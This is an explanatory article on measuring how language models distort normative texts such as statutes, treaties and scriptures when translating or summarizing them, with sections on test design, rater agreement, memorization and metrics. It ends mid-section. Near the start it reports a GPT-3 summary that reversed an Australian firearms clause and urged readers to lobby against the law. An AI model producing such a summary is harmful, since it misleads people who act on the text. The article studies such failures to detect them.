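# Measuring interpretive drift when language models translate or summarize normative texts

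## What interpretive drift is

Interpretive drift is a difference between a normative text and its rendering in what they require or permit, or in which values they put first. A normative text, such as a constitution, statute, treaty or scripture, states what people must, may or should do, or which values come first, and some community treats it as binding or authoritative. A rendering is any translation, paraphrase or summary of that text. Many people know normative texts only through renderings, which are increasingly produced by large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues.

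Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) describe an early example in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, from tests they ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2021. One input was the statement of principles from a 1996 Australian firearms act, which followed a massacre of 35 people at Port Arthur. Under that clause, owning and using a gun is a "privilege that is conditional on the overriding need to ensure public safety". The clause also covers strict controls, safe storage and a national approach to gun control.

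The team generated six summaries using two of OpenAI's preset prompts, "TL;DR" and "Summarize for a second grader". Four kept the clause's ranking of values reasonably well. One blamed the Greens, an Australian political party. The other described a government plan to ban automatic and semi-automatic weapons and make every owner prove a "genuine reason". It presented the plan as the first step towards confiscating all firearms and ending the right to self-defence, and urged Australians to have their representatives vote against the bill.

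The "bill" had been law for 25 years. The clause contains no right to self-defence, and it puts public safety above ownership, whereas the output put ownership first. The output was right about the 1996 ban on automatic and semi-automatic weapons, but the input never mentioned it, so the model must have supplied it from its training data. Someone checking that detail against the historical record would have accepted it.

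### Four kinds of change

Translations and summaries depart from their sources for different reasons, and most departures are not evidence of bias. Here is how four kinds of departure might look with the firearms clause.

- A plain error: the summary has the Act promote a state-by-state approach to gun control, where the clause has a national one.
- An omission forced by length: a ten-word summary keeps the priority of public safety and drops safe storage.
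- Flattening, which weakens strong positions on every side and pulls them toward a middle: the summary has the Act "balance" public safety against owners' interests, and the same model turns a constitutional right to bear arms into a similar balance.
- Directional drift, which favours particular values or positions when averaged over many texts and runs: across dozens of gun laws, strict and lax, the summaries move towards owners' rights more often and further than they move away.

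A little algebra shows why the question of systematic bias turns on directional drift. Place each source on a scale s from −1 (public safety always wins) to +1 (the owner's liberty always wins). Place its rendering on the same scale, and let d be the rendering's position minus the source's. As a rough model:

d = a − k·s + e

The term e covers one-off errors and omissions, which average out to about zero over enough texts if they have no pattern. The term k measures flattening, the shift of each text towards the centre from whichever side it started on. The term a measures directional drift, the shift that remains regardless of the source's position.

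Suppose k is 0.5 and a is zero. A strict law at −0.8 comes out at −0.4 and a permissive one at +0.8 comes out at +0.4, so the two shifts cancel. Anyone who tested only strict laws would see every summary move 0.4 towards gun rights and would report a bias that isn't there. Flattening doesn't favour a side, but it can still damage a text, particularly one meant to be strict.

A short summary has to omit something, and that alone should not count as bias. But if a model habitually drops the exceptions that protect one group and keeps those that protect another, the omissions no longer average out and become directional drift, even though the word limit forced each of them.

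The GPT-3 warning was worse than flattening, which alone can move a text toward the middle but not past it to the other side. This one case does not establish that the drift was directional. One reversal in six runs is compatible with a true reversal rate anywhere from below 1% to above 60%, and a single clause cannot show which way a model leans across many. Johnson and colleagues reply that even rare reversals matter when a model serves millions of people. That is a good argument about harm but not evidence of direction, so their case for an American lean has to rest on the other texts they tried.

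### Why normative texts are a special case

Any summary can drift, but in a normative text a whole obligation can depend on a single modal verb. Another of the team's inputs, an extract from UNESCO's draft recommendation on the ethics of AI, has an example in consecutive sentences: everyone involved with AI systems "must" comply with the applicable environmental law, and they "should" reduce the systems' environmental impact. Swapping the verbs would turn the legal duty into advice and the advice into a duty, while the topic and nearly all of the vocabulary stayed the same. The swap would change the deontic force, that is, whether a clause commands, forbids, permits or recommends.

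Vague wording is often deliberate. Drafters leave a phrase open so that parties who disagree can all sign, or so that later courts can apply it to cases nobody foresaw. The United Nations convention on discrimination against women obliges states to take "all appropriate measures" against discrimination in marriage and family life, which leaves each state some room to judge what is appropriate. In one GPT-3 summary, states "shall make sure" that women hold equal rights with men over the size of their families. The summary keeps the value of equality but removes the room for judgement, and arguably turns a duty to take measures into a duty to guarantee a result. A faithful rendering of an open phrase has to stay open, or at least stay within the accepted readings, which are the interpretations that competent readers of any school recognise as defensible.

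Finally, people act on these texts. Someone who looks up a tenancy law or a dietary rule usually wants to know what to do, and may be unable to check the original, especially if it is in a language they don't read. The GPT-3 warning, for example, came with an instruction to lobby against the law it misdescribed.

### The Treaty of Waitangi

People produced this kind of drift long before machines did. The best-documented case may be the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs (rangatira) that became a founding document of New Zealand. British officials drafted it in English, and missionaries translated it into Māori overnight. On 5 February the assembled chiefs heard the Māori text and spoken explanations from William Hobson, the Crown's representative, and his agents. Signing began the next day. According to *Signing of te Tiriti*, a guide from the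 Waitangi Tribunal, the commission that hears Māori claims under the Treaty, over 500 Māori had signed by the end of the year, but only 39 of them signed a sheet with the English text, so nearly all agreed to the translation rather than the original.

The Tribunal's guide and NZHistory, the government's history site, both compare the two versions article by article.

| | English text | Māori text |
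|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | The chiefs give the Queen "all the rights and powers of sovereignty" | The chiefs give the Queen "te kawanatanga katoa", the complete government |
| Article 2, on authority | The Queen guarantees "exclusive and undisturbed possession" of lands, forests, fisheries and other properties | The Queen guarantees "te tino rangatiratanga", the unqualified exercise of chieftainship over lands, villages and treasures |
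| Article 2, on land sales | Only the Crown may buy Māori land | The chiefs will sell land to the Queen at an agreed price; whether only she may buy is unclear |
| Article 3 | Royal protection and the rights of British subjects | Royal protection and the same rights ("tikanga") as the people of England |

"Sovereignty" had no direct Māori equivalent, because chiefs held authority over their own areas and no one ruled the whole country. The translators used "kawanatanga", built from the English word "governor". Māori knew the term from the New Testament, where it described men such as Pontius Pilate, and from the governor of New South Wales. Both men held delegated office under a distant ruler, which is much less than sovereignty. Hugh Kawharu, a former Tribunal member whose English version appears in the Waitangi Tribunal's *Translation of the te reo Māori text*, notes that nothing in the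 signatories' experience could have led them to understand "government" in the sovereign sense.

In the first two articles, the chiefs give up less and keep more in the Māori text than in the English. Article 3 is closer to the English, and NZHistory reports that people consider it a fair translation. But Kawharu points out that "tikanga" also means customs, so the chiefs may have heard a promise to protect their own way of life. Drift can therefore be large in one clause of a document and slight in the next.

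Historians still disagree about why the two texts differ. Some blame haste and amateur drafting, while others think the missionary Henry Williams chose words that would win agreement. The cause matters little for measuring drift, since the texts differ either way.

At a signing in April 1840, the northern chief Nōpera Pana-kareao said that "the shadow of the land will go to the Queen" while the substance would stay with Māori. The encyclopedia Te Ara's *The Treaty of Waitangi* records that he had reversed his view a year later. By then Hobson had proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country. The chief Hōne Heke challenged that sovereignty, and war broke out in the north in 1845. Larger wars began in 1860. NZHistory's *Treaty events 1850-99* reports that government land confiscations after 1863 affected about 1.5 million acres. In 1877 the country's Chief Justice dismissed the Treaty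 as a "legal nullity". By 1891 Māori owned less than 40% of the North Island and almost nothing in the South.

All this had several causes. Settlers wanted land, the northern economy had collapsed, and the courts and parliament had their own ways of breaking up Māori ownership. NZHistory also says it is widely accepted that the words "kawanatanga" and "tino rangatiratanga" contributed to the later dispute over how much authority the chiefs had kept.

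That dispute is still open. The Waitangi Tribunal concluded in *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) that the chiefs who signed that month had agreed to share power but had not given up authority over their own people. It based this on what the chiefs assented to after hearing the explanations, not on what Britain intended but failed to make clear. The NZ Herald noted that the finding reversed statements in the Tribunal's earlier reports. The historian Ned Fletcher starts from the English draft instead. He concludes, in a study described in the University of Auckland's *Ned Fletcher* (2023), that "sovereignty" in that draft meant sovereignty over the British settlers only. If he is right, the translation drifted much less than most people think, and much of the drift came afterwards, in how officials read the English. Measuring drift therefore requires first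 deciding what the source meant.

New Zealand law has tried to address the gap by referring to the "principles" of the Treaty. A bill to define those principles in statute failed by 112 votes to 11 in April 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice. People then argued over the Treaty provisions in other laws. In July 2026 the Tribunal recommended that the government immediately pause its programme of changes to those provisions (Tukaki, 2026, *Waitangi Tribunal Calls for Immediate Halt to Treaty Clause Reforms*).

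### Technical terms

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The same prompt can therefore produce four accurate summaries and one that reverses the text's meaning.

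Temperature, written T, controls how adventurous the draw is. The probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Say the model favours one word over another by 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1. At 2 the odds shrink to 3 to 1, and at 0.3 they grow to about 1,500 to 1. As T approaches zero the likeliest token nearly always wins, so repeated runs look alike and the less likely renderings disappear from view. Johnson and colleagues ran the firearms test at 0.3, so a loose setting does not explain the reversal. What may explain it is that each token becomes part of the context for the next. The output began "The Australian government wants to ban", which reads like a campaign post, and the likeliest continuation of a campaign post is more campaigning.

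A text embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a model computes from a passage so that passages with similar content get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the lists when treated as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the passages are unrelated. This score measures overall similarity and does not show which part of the meaning differs.

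In textual entailment, one statement (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis) if a person who accepted the premise would normally conclude that the hypothesis is true. The firearms clause, taken as the premise, entails "gun ownership depends on public safety" and contradicts "gun ownership takes priority over public safety". "The Act bans semi-automatic rifles" is neutral, because the clause neither supports it nor rules it out, even if it is true of the wider reforms. A summary may leave things out, so the source should entail the summary but need not be entailed by it, while a full paraphrase and its source should entail each other.

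A classifier is a model that assigns each input a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability. One might sort clauses into duties, prohibitions and permissions, and another might sort sentences by the value they prioritize. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and they reproduce the labellers' habits. They can also make more errors of a particular kind in one type of text than in another. If a classifier mistakes "should" for "must" more often in summaries than in legal prose, a language model will appear to turn recommendations into duties when it summarizes, even if it copied every verb correctly.

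## Designing a test: passages, accepted readings, controls and number of runs

Testers have to make most of the decisions in a drift test before the model produces any output. Someone who picks the passages or decides what they mean after reading the renderings can find almost any bias they look for. The sensible order is to choose the passages, write down which readings each one allows, set up controls, and then work out how many runs it takes to answer the question.

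### Choosing passages

The test passages should come from a clearly defined population, such as every firearms statute in force in the American and Australian states, and be selected by a rule that would give anyone who followed it the same list. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) used such a rule to select passages from two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen. They divided each work into ten roughly equal parts and took the opening paragraph of each part, however easy or contentious it was.

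A random draw with a published seed (the number that lets anyone repeat the draw) works just as well. It can favour difficult passages if the tester records each passage's chance of being selected. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), Metzger had three models translate 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, the classical language of the Theravada canon, and drew 3,000 of the 46,479 translations for checking. The draw deliberately over-represented translations that looked risky, and a panel of judge models found a major error in 6.9% of the sample. Metzger then weighted each risk group by its true size and estimated a rate of 2.9% for the whole collection. This correction is impossible if passages were collected because their renderings went wrong, so such a collection can show that failures happen but not how often.

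Exclusion rules also need care, and it is safer to base them only on features of the source text. *PaliBench* (Metzger and Phophichit, 2026) compared model translations with three published English versions and kept 1,700 of 4,003 candidate passages. Most of its exclusion rules look harmless, such as those that dropped passages lacking one of the translations and near-copies of other passages, which occur because Pali scripture repeats its formulas. But it also dropped every passage whose longest English version was more than twice the length of its shortest. That rule catches alignment mistakes, but it may also remove the passages where the translators disagreed most about how much to spell out, which a drift test should include.

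The sample also needs similar numbers of texts with opposing values, so that flattening is not mistaken for a lean toward one side. The simplest way is to sort the population first (for example, into strict and permissive gun laws, or constitutions with and without an established church) and draw equally from each group. Someone who knows the field should sort the source texts without seeing any renderings.

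### Fixing what the original allows

For each passage, the tester needs a written list of accepted readings. A useful list states what every rendering must convey, what no rendering may convey, and what the source leaves open. For example, if a passage sets out a duty to take "all appropriate measures" against discrimination in marriage, every rendering must convey a duty to act, none may reduce it to a suggestion, and the choice of measures stays open.

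The simplest reference to test against is one respected translation, which is good enough for catching a lost "not" or a wrong number. It fails where respected translators differ. Translators have rendered the Pali word "dukkha" as "suffering", "stress" and "unsatisfactoriness", and each choice reflects a view of Buddhist doctrine. If the test accepts only one translator's version, it will mark a model down for using another's.

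Using several translations avoids that. Metzger and Phophichit used versions by three Buddhist monks, Bhikkhu Bodhi, Bhikkhu Sujato and Bhikkhu Thanissaro, and treated none as definitive. They turned each translation into an embedding, averaged the three human embeddings, and computed

normalized drift = (model's distance from the average) / (mean distance of the three humans from the average)

where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. They counted anything above 2 as an outlier, beyond the normal range of human disagreement. Of the ten models they ran in early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro exceeded 2 on 3.4% of passages and Llama 3.3 70B on 40.3%.

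That threshold is stricter than it looks, because each human translation makes up a third of the average and pulls it closer, while the model's translation doesn't affect it. If human translations vary randomly around a common centre, a new translation's expected distance from the average is about (n + 1)/(n − 1) times that of the n translations used to calculate it. With three translators the factor is 2, so an equally good fourth human would score about 2 on average and would exceed the threshold on many passages. The best four models exceeded it on fewer than 7%, probably because their translations were closer to the middle of the three human versions than an independent human's would be. A fairer baseline would score each human against the other two, and the model against the same pairs.

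### Expert panels and Cohen's kappa

Many normative texts have no published translations to compare against, and summaries rarely have any reference. Researchers usually rely instead on a panel of experts who read the source and judge each rendering. Zainaldin and colleagues hid which model had produced each translation and shuffled the order. At least two experts marked errors in every passage, then met and discussed them until they agreed completely. Discussion improves the final labels, but the final agreement doesn't show how far the experts agreed beforehand, so a panel should measure its agreement before anyone confers.

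Raw percentages flatter a panel, because two people who label at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 translations that the panel of judge models had also labelled.

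| Label | Metzger | Judge panel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 310 | 213 | 208 |
| Minor error | 99 | 170 | 69 |
| Major error | 91 | 117 | 85 |

They agreed on 208 + 69 + 85 = 362 translations, so p_o is 362/500, or 0.724. For chance agreement, multiply the two shares for each label and add the results:

p_e = (310 × 213 + 99 × 170 + 91 × 117) / 500² = 0.374

κ = (0.724 − 0.374) / (1 − 0.374) = 0.559

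So the panel's agreement with Metzger was a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The table also shows the direction of the disagreement, which kappa does not. The panel found errors in 102 translations that Metzger considered valid and missed only 5 of the 190 errors Metzger found, so nearly all the disagreement over whether there was an error came from the panel being stricter. In a drift test, it would matter a great deal if the panel were stricter with one side's texts, and the only way to find out is to compute agreement separately for each side.

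Kappa also drops sharply when drift is rare. If two raters each flag 5 of 100 clauses and have 2 in common, they agree on 94 clauses. Chance alone would give agreement on 90.5, so kappa is only 0.37. When drift is rare, it is better to report the counts alongside kappa.

Some disagreement between raters comes from ambiguity in the text. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) had linguists look for summary sentences that a careful reader could call either faithful or unfaithful, depending on the interpretation. They found 131 among 770 sentences from meeting summaries (17%), with a kappa of about 0.73. Raters in a drift test therefore need a third option, "depends on the reading", and space to write down which reading.

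A judge model's split answers do not identify ambiguous cases. Koupaee and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B, an older model, 41 times whether each sentence was faithful and treated a near-even split as a sign of ambiguity. This method detected ambiguity with a balanced accuracy of 52.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to 71.4% when several copies of the model argued from assigned opposing positions and the model then looked for sound arguments on both sides. Human panels can use the same method, with one expert making the best case that a rendering is acceptable and another making the best case that it isn't.

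### Treaties with several authentic texts

Article 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) covers treaties authenticated in two or more languages. Each authenticated text is equally authoritative unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise. Any other translation, including a model's, has no such status. The terms are presumed to have the same meaning in every authentic text. If a comparison reveals a difference that the ordinary methods of interpretation cannot remove, the interpreter must adopt "the meaning which best reconciles the texts", taking into account the treaty's object and purpose.

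When courts look for a meaning shared by a treaty's different language versions, they sometimes choose the narrower sense and sometimes the broader one. Hansen-Lohrey (2025), in *Reconciling Divergent Meanings in the Interpretation of Multilingual Treaties*, describes a 1989 case between the United States and Italy in which the English text had "interests" and the Italian had "diritti reali", a narrower term for property rights. The International Court of Justice chose the narrow sense, which fitted both texts. In a trade dispute over Canadian softwood lumber, the English "goods" could be broad or narrow, but the French "biens" and the Spanish "bienes" were broad, so the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body chose the broad sense.

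Sometimes the language versions of a text share no single meaning. Under Africa's 1969 refugee convention, people who flee events "seriously disturbing public order" can qualify as refugees. According to Hansen-Lohrey, the English "public order" covers peace and safety, the French "ordre public" also covers the protection of individual rights, and the Arabic "al-nizam al-'amm" extends to public morality as well. A model that translates "ordre public" as "public order" uses the dictionary equivalent but may narrow the group of people the treaty protects.

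Treaties like this are useful test material because the differences between their official versions are on record. A tester can have a model translate the French text and compare the result with the authentic English, accepting both readings where the official versions differ. The presumption that the versions have the same meaning is a legal rule, not a finding about language, and Hansen-Lohrey cites Christopher Kuner's view that discrepancies are probably the norm. Martino, in *Determining Indeterminacy*, argues that Article 33 provides a "mere veneer of certainty". This uncertainty is a serious problem for a judge, who has to settle on one meaning, but a tester can keep several.

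### If no reading is neutral

A sceptic can also object that whoever writes the list of accepted readings is interpreting the text too, so a drift score only measures the distance between the model and the panel. Experts do disagree about how to read such texts. Three arbitration tribunals had to decide whether an investment treaty between Turkey and Turkmenistan required investors to try the local courts first. The English and Russian texts seemed to differ, and the tribunals reached three different conclusions.

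A test can check whether a translation or summary falls outside the accepted readings, even though the sceptic is right that no test can measure its distance from a neutral reading. People who disagree about the best interpretation often agree about what is plainly wrong. For example, a tribunal that considered local courts compulsory and one that considered them optional would both reject a summary in which investors are forbidden to use them.

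A test can also check for narrowing. A single translation or summary narrows the text when it settles a point the source left open, for example by turning "appropriate measures" into a guarantee. A model can narrow a text across many outputs, even if each is defensible on its own, when nearly all of them follow the same reading. One simple measure of this is the effective number of readings, 1 / Σ p², where p is the share of outputs that follow each reading. With three readings, it ranges from 1, when every output follows the same reading, to 3, when the outputs split evenly.

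Metzger and Phophichit recorded which of three human translators each model most resembled on each passage. DeepSeek v3.2 was closest to Bodhi on 73.5% of passages, to Thanissaro on 18.8% and to Sujato on 7.8%, which gives an effective number of 1.7 translators. Gemini 3 Pro was more evenly split, with an effective number of 2.5. Eight of the ten models were closest to Bodhi on most passages.

Metzger and Phophichit see a risk that readers will meet one homogenized voice instead of several legitimate ones. That is plausible, but Bodhi's translation is also the closest of the three to the average, so any translation near the average will tend to resemble it most. They doubt that this explains the whole pattern, but they can't tell from their data. Adding a fourth human translation to the comparison would help.

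The dispute then shifts to who counts as a competent reader. The tester has to make that choice, but can show how much it affects the results by keeping a separate list of accepted readings for each school of interpretation and scoring every rendering against each list. If a model's renderings favor gun owners by every list, the choice of panel does not explain the lean. If they do so by only one, the tester should report which school's list it was.

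### A human baseline and repeated runs

A model's drift is hard to interpret without knowing how much people drift on the same task. For a human baseline, competent people translate or summarize the same passages under the same instructions and word limit, and raters receive their work mixed in with the model's. Published translations are a weak substitute because their translators had the whole document and no word limit, while a model in a test often sees only one passage.

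Human translations are not a neutral baseline either. McGovern, Sirin and Lippincott (2025), in *Characterizing the Effects of Translation on Intertextuality using Multilingual Embedding Spaces*, measured how strongly New Testament verses echo the Hebrew Bible verses they refer to. They divided the similarity of each linked pair by that of a control pair, in which a random verse from the same chapter replaced one of the two. Across the two testaments, the ratio was 1.31 in the ancient Greek, 1.48 in a machine translation into English and 1.69 in a human one. The human translators may have strengthened the links, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

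Their main example also shows how a baseline can go wrong. The human translation, the King James Bible, has "sins" in both Isaiah 43:25 and Hebrews 8:12, while in the Greek they compared, the usual word for sin appears only in Hebrews. The two verses already have a similarity of 0.332 in the Greek, and this nearly doubles to 0.656 in the English. They conclude that the translator's choice of words amplified the link. But the King James translators worked on Isaiah from the Hebrew, and the Hebrew verse does contain a word for sins. The people and the machine were therefore translating different originals, whereas a fair baseline would give both the same source text.

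Repeated runs help distinguish the readings a model produces consistently from those that appear by chance. Each run should start in a fresh session with the same prompt and settings, and the tester should record the exact model version, because providers update their models. It also helps to try several wordings of the instruction, since a lean toward one reading that appears only with "explain this to a child" is partly caused by that prompt.

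### Mirrored pairs

A mirrored pair is two texts that match as closely as possible but rank two values in opposite order. The counterpart to the Australian clause would make safety measures conditional on an overriding right to own guns.

Pairs separate directional drift from flattening. In the rough model d = a − k·s + e, the two texts in a pair are at −s and +s. Averaging their shifts cancels the flattening term and leaves a, the directional drift, while half the difference between the shifts gives k·s. Suppose the strict text moves from −0.8 to −0.3 and the permissive one from +0.8 to +0.5. The shifts are +0.5 and −0.3, and their average is +0.1, a small lean toward owners. Half their difference is 0.4, which makes k 0.5, so most of the movement is flattening.

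Real pairs, such as two states' laws on the same subject, are rarely exact mirrors and may differ in length or clarity. Edited pairs match much better, but the reversed version can be a law that no country has passed. A model may shift its rendering of an unfamiliar text toward the famous one it resembles, which will look like a political lean. A test should therefore use both kinds of pairs and include edited pairs in which neither version is well known. People should also translate or summarize the pairs, because only the lean that remains after subtracting theirs counts against the model.

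### Back-translation

In back-translation, a second translator turns the translation back into the source language, and the tester compares the result with the original. This appeals to people who can't read the target language. But the second translation can add errors, and it can also repair errors made in the first. If a model weakens "must" to "should" in Spanish, a second model may restore "must" in English because such clauses usually use it, and the comparison will miss the error. If the text is famous, the second model may reproduce the original from memory.

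Metzger tested back-translation on the 3,000 sampled translations by having GPT-5.5 translate each one back into Pali. Reviewing the 20% whose back-translations matched the source least would have caught 67.1% of the major errors. Selecting translations by a simpler score, which combined how unusual the Pali was with how far the translation differed from other models' versions, would have caught 71.0%. Using both methods raised that only to 72.5%, because they mostly found the same errors. Back-translation therefore detects some errors, but a close match with the source is poor evidence that the translation preserved a clause's meaning.

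Repeated round-trip translation might make a model's preferences easier to see. In *From Human Strategy to Algorithmic Bias*, a Polish research proposal, Rapacz plans to translate New Testament passages back and forth many times, on the hypothesis that each cycle strengthens those preferences. The project has no reported results yet. Even if the method works, it would show the direction of a model's bias but not how large that bias is in a single translation.

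### Memorized translations

A model trained on a published translation may reproduce it from memory. The test then measures the human translator's choices and shows little about how the model would handle an unfamiliar text. The risk is highest for very popular texts such as the major scriptures, which testers like to use. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models reproduced more text word for word from more popular books.

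Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, compared otherwise similar models trained with and without the test material. Training on source and translation together raised scores by up to 30 points on BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. The effect was about 2.5 times as large in a model with 8 billion parameters as in one with 1 billion. Training on only the source or only the translation had a small and inconsistent effect. Parallel Bibles and bilingual treaty collections, which print the two side by side, are therefore the riskiest sources of test passages.

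Removing the test document from the training data may not remove all of its wording, because statutes and scriptures contain many stock formulas that may also appear in other documents. In *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026), a study of translation from Egyptian hieroglyphs into German, models scored 29 to 47 BLEU points higher on items whose translations were in the training data. Some of that gap may arise because stock phrases are easy to translate. But half of the 16 exactly matching translations also appeared in the training data under other source documents, and one short formula occurred 87 times.

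Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data, but several checks remain:

- Give the model the first line of a published translation and see whether it continues word for word.
- Look for long runs of shared wording between the model's rendering and published ones. Kocyigit and colleagues treated a test item as contaminated when a single match covered more than 70% of it, and a similar cut-off could work here.
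- Change a detail in the source, such as a number or a "not", and see whether the rendering follows the change or the familiar text.
- Include texts that nobody has translated, or laws that passed after the model's training ended.

Zainaldin and colleagues tested models on two works by Galen, one with two published English translations and one with none. Experts scored the models' translations 95.2 out of 100 for the previously translated work and 79.9 for the untranslated one. Leaving out three difficult passages cut the gap to 2.1 points, so the models could translate Greek they had not seen in English. But BLEU scores stayed about 47% lower on the untranslated work, which suggests that the models borrowed published wording where it existed. The BLEU comparison is confounded, because the translated work had two reference translations and the other had only one, and a second reference tends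 to raise BLEU by itself.

### How many runs

In the GPT-3 test of the Australian gun clause, one summary in six reversed the law. An exact 95% interval shows how little that pins down. The lower limit is the rate p at which one or more reversals in six would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.4%

The upper limit is the rate at which one reversal or none would occur only 2.5% of the time:

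(1 − p)⁶ + 6p(1 − p)⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 64%

The number of runs needed depends on the rarest fault that matters. If a fault occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| True rate of the fault | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
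| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 59 runs show no fault, the tester can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. At that confidence level, the upper limit after n clean runs is approximately 3/n.

### Why many runs of one passage do not replace many passages

Fifty-nine runs are the right design for a question about one passage, such as when a ministry plans to publish a summary of one Act, but they can't show whether a model has a general slant. A thousand runs on the Australian clause would measure very precisely how the model handles that clause. They would not show whether the cause of any drift is the subject of guns, an odd phrase in the clause, or campaign posts about that law in the training data.

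The arithmetic is simple. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of average drift from one passage to another, and σ_w the standard deviation between runs of the same passage. With m passages and r runs of each, the standard error of the overall average is

SE = √(σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(m·r))

More runs per passage shrink only the second term. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.3 on the scale from −1 to +1, and the budget allows 600 outputs. One passage with 600 runs gives a standard error of 0.30, which is too large to detect a lean of 0.1. Sixty passages with ten runs each give 0.04, and 600 passages with one run each give 0.017.

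In practice passages cost far more than runs, because experts have to write the accepted readings for each one. If a passage costs C to prepare and each run costs c to generate and score, the most efficient number of runs per passage is

r = √((C/c) × (σ_w²/σ_b²))

If results vary as much between runs of the same passage as they do between passages, and adding a passage costs 25 times as much as adding a run, the most efficient number of runs per passage is five. A short pilot can provide estimates of the between-run and between-passage standard deviations.

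Ten clauses from one statute also carry less information than ten clauses from different statutes, because they share a drafter, a subject and perhaps a public controversy. Metzger faced a similar problem with several translations of one passage, and kept them all in either the training data or the test data when tuning an error detector. A tester can calculate the final interval with the bootstrap, which redraws the sample thousands of times and recalculates the result each time. Each redraw should pick whole documents, with all their passages and runs, because redrawing single outputs would treat 600 runs of one clause as 600 separate pieces of evidence.

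By the standard formula, a test needs about (2.8 × σ/δ)² independent mirrored pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average lean of size δ at the 5% significance level. Here σ is the standard deviation of the pair averages. If σ is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the test needs 71 pairs. The tester should fix the number in advance, because adding pairs until the result looks significant will eventually show a lean in a model that has none.

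## What standard translation and summary scores measure, and what they miss

A test of 71 mirrored pairs with five runs per text produces 710 renderings. Few expert panels can read that many closely, so testers look for automatic scores. Researchers have developed many of these for translation and summarization, mostly to compare the overall quality of systems. A score that works well for that purpose can still be nearly useless for checking whether a clause still requires the same thing after translation or summarization.

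An invented licensing rule makes the differences easy to see: "The licensing authority shall refuse an application unless the applicant has a genuine reason."

### Word overlap

The oldest scores count the words that a rendering shares with a reference, which is a person's translation or summary of the same text. ROUGE, a family of summarization scores, has several versions. ROUGE-1 compares single words. Its precision is the share of the rendering's words that also occur in the reference, and its recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the rendering. The usual headline figure combines them:

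F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order.

BLEU, the traditional translation score, combines the precision of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four (p₁ to p₄):

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B penalizes short renderings, which could otherwise score well by including only a few words likely to match the reference. It is 1 unless the rendering is shorter than the reference, in which case it is exp(1 − r/c), where r and c are the word counts of the reference and the rendering.

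If a rendering changes "shall" to "may" in the licensing rule, 13 of the 14 words still match the reference, so precision, recall and F1 are all 13/14, or 0.93. Eleven of 13 word pairs, 9 of 12 triples and 7 of 11 four-word runs also match, so BLEU is 78.

| Rendering | Effect on the rule | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "any application" instead of "an application" | None | 0.93 | 78 |
| "may refuse" instead of "shall refuse" | A duty becomes a choice | 0.93 | 78 |
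| "if the applicant has" instead of "unless the applicant has" | The rule is reversed | 0.93 | 78 |
| "The licensing authority shall refuse an application." | The exception disappears | 0.67 | 37 |
| "Without a genuine reason, the applicant must be turned down by the authority." | None | 0.52 | 0 |

Reversing the law lowers the scores exactly as much as a harmless change of article. The faithful paraphrase scores lowest on both metrics, and its BLEU score is zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where such extremes average out, but a drift test has to assess each clause separately.

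Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, trace the problem to weighting every word equally, although a few words carry most of the meaning. In a statute, these words are often "shall", "unless" and "not". The problem is worse in longer texts. In a 1,400-word Act, changing one "shall" to "may" would lower ROUGE-1 by less than 0.001.

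### Embedding similarity

BERTScore measures how similar tokens are instead of counting exact matches. A language model called BERT turns each token of the rendering and the reference into an embedding that depends on the words around it. BERTScore then matches each token with the token in the other text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its own. The average similarity over the rendering's tokens is the precision, and the average over the reference's tokens is the recall.

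The faithful paraphrase should score better with BERTScore, because "refuse" and "turned down" have similar embeddings. But "shall" and "may" also have similar embeddings, because they occur in the same kinds of sentence. If their similarity were 0.8 and the other 13 words matched perfectly, the score would be (13 + 0.8)/14, or 0.99. BERTScore therefore penalizes the faithful paraphrase less, but it also makes the lost duty even harder to detect.

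### Trained translation metrics

COMET is trained on translations that people have rated. A multilingual language model converts the source, the translation and a reference into embeddings, and a smaller network uses these to predict the rating a person would give. COMET-Kiwi predicts the rating from the source and translation alone. This makes it attractive for normative texts, many of which have no reference translation.

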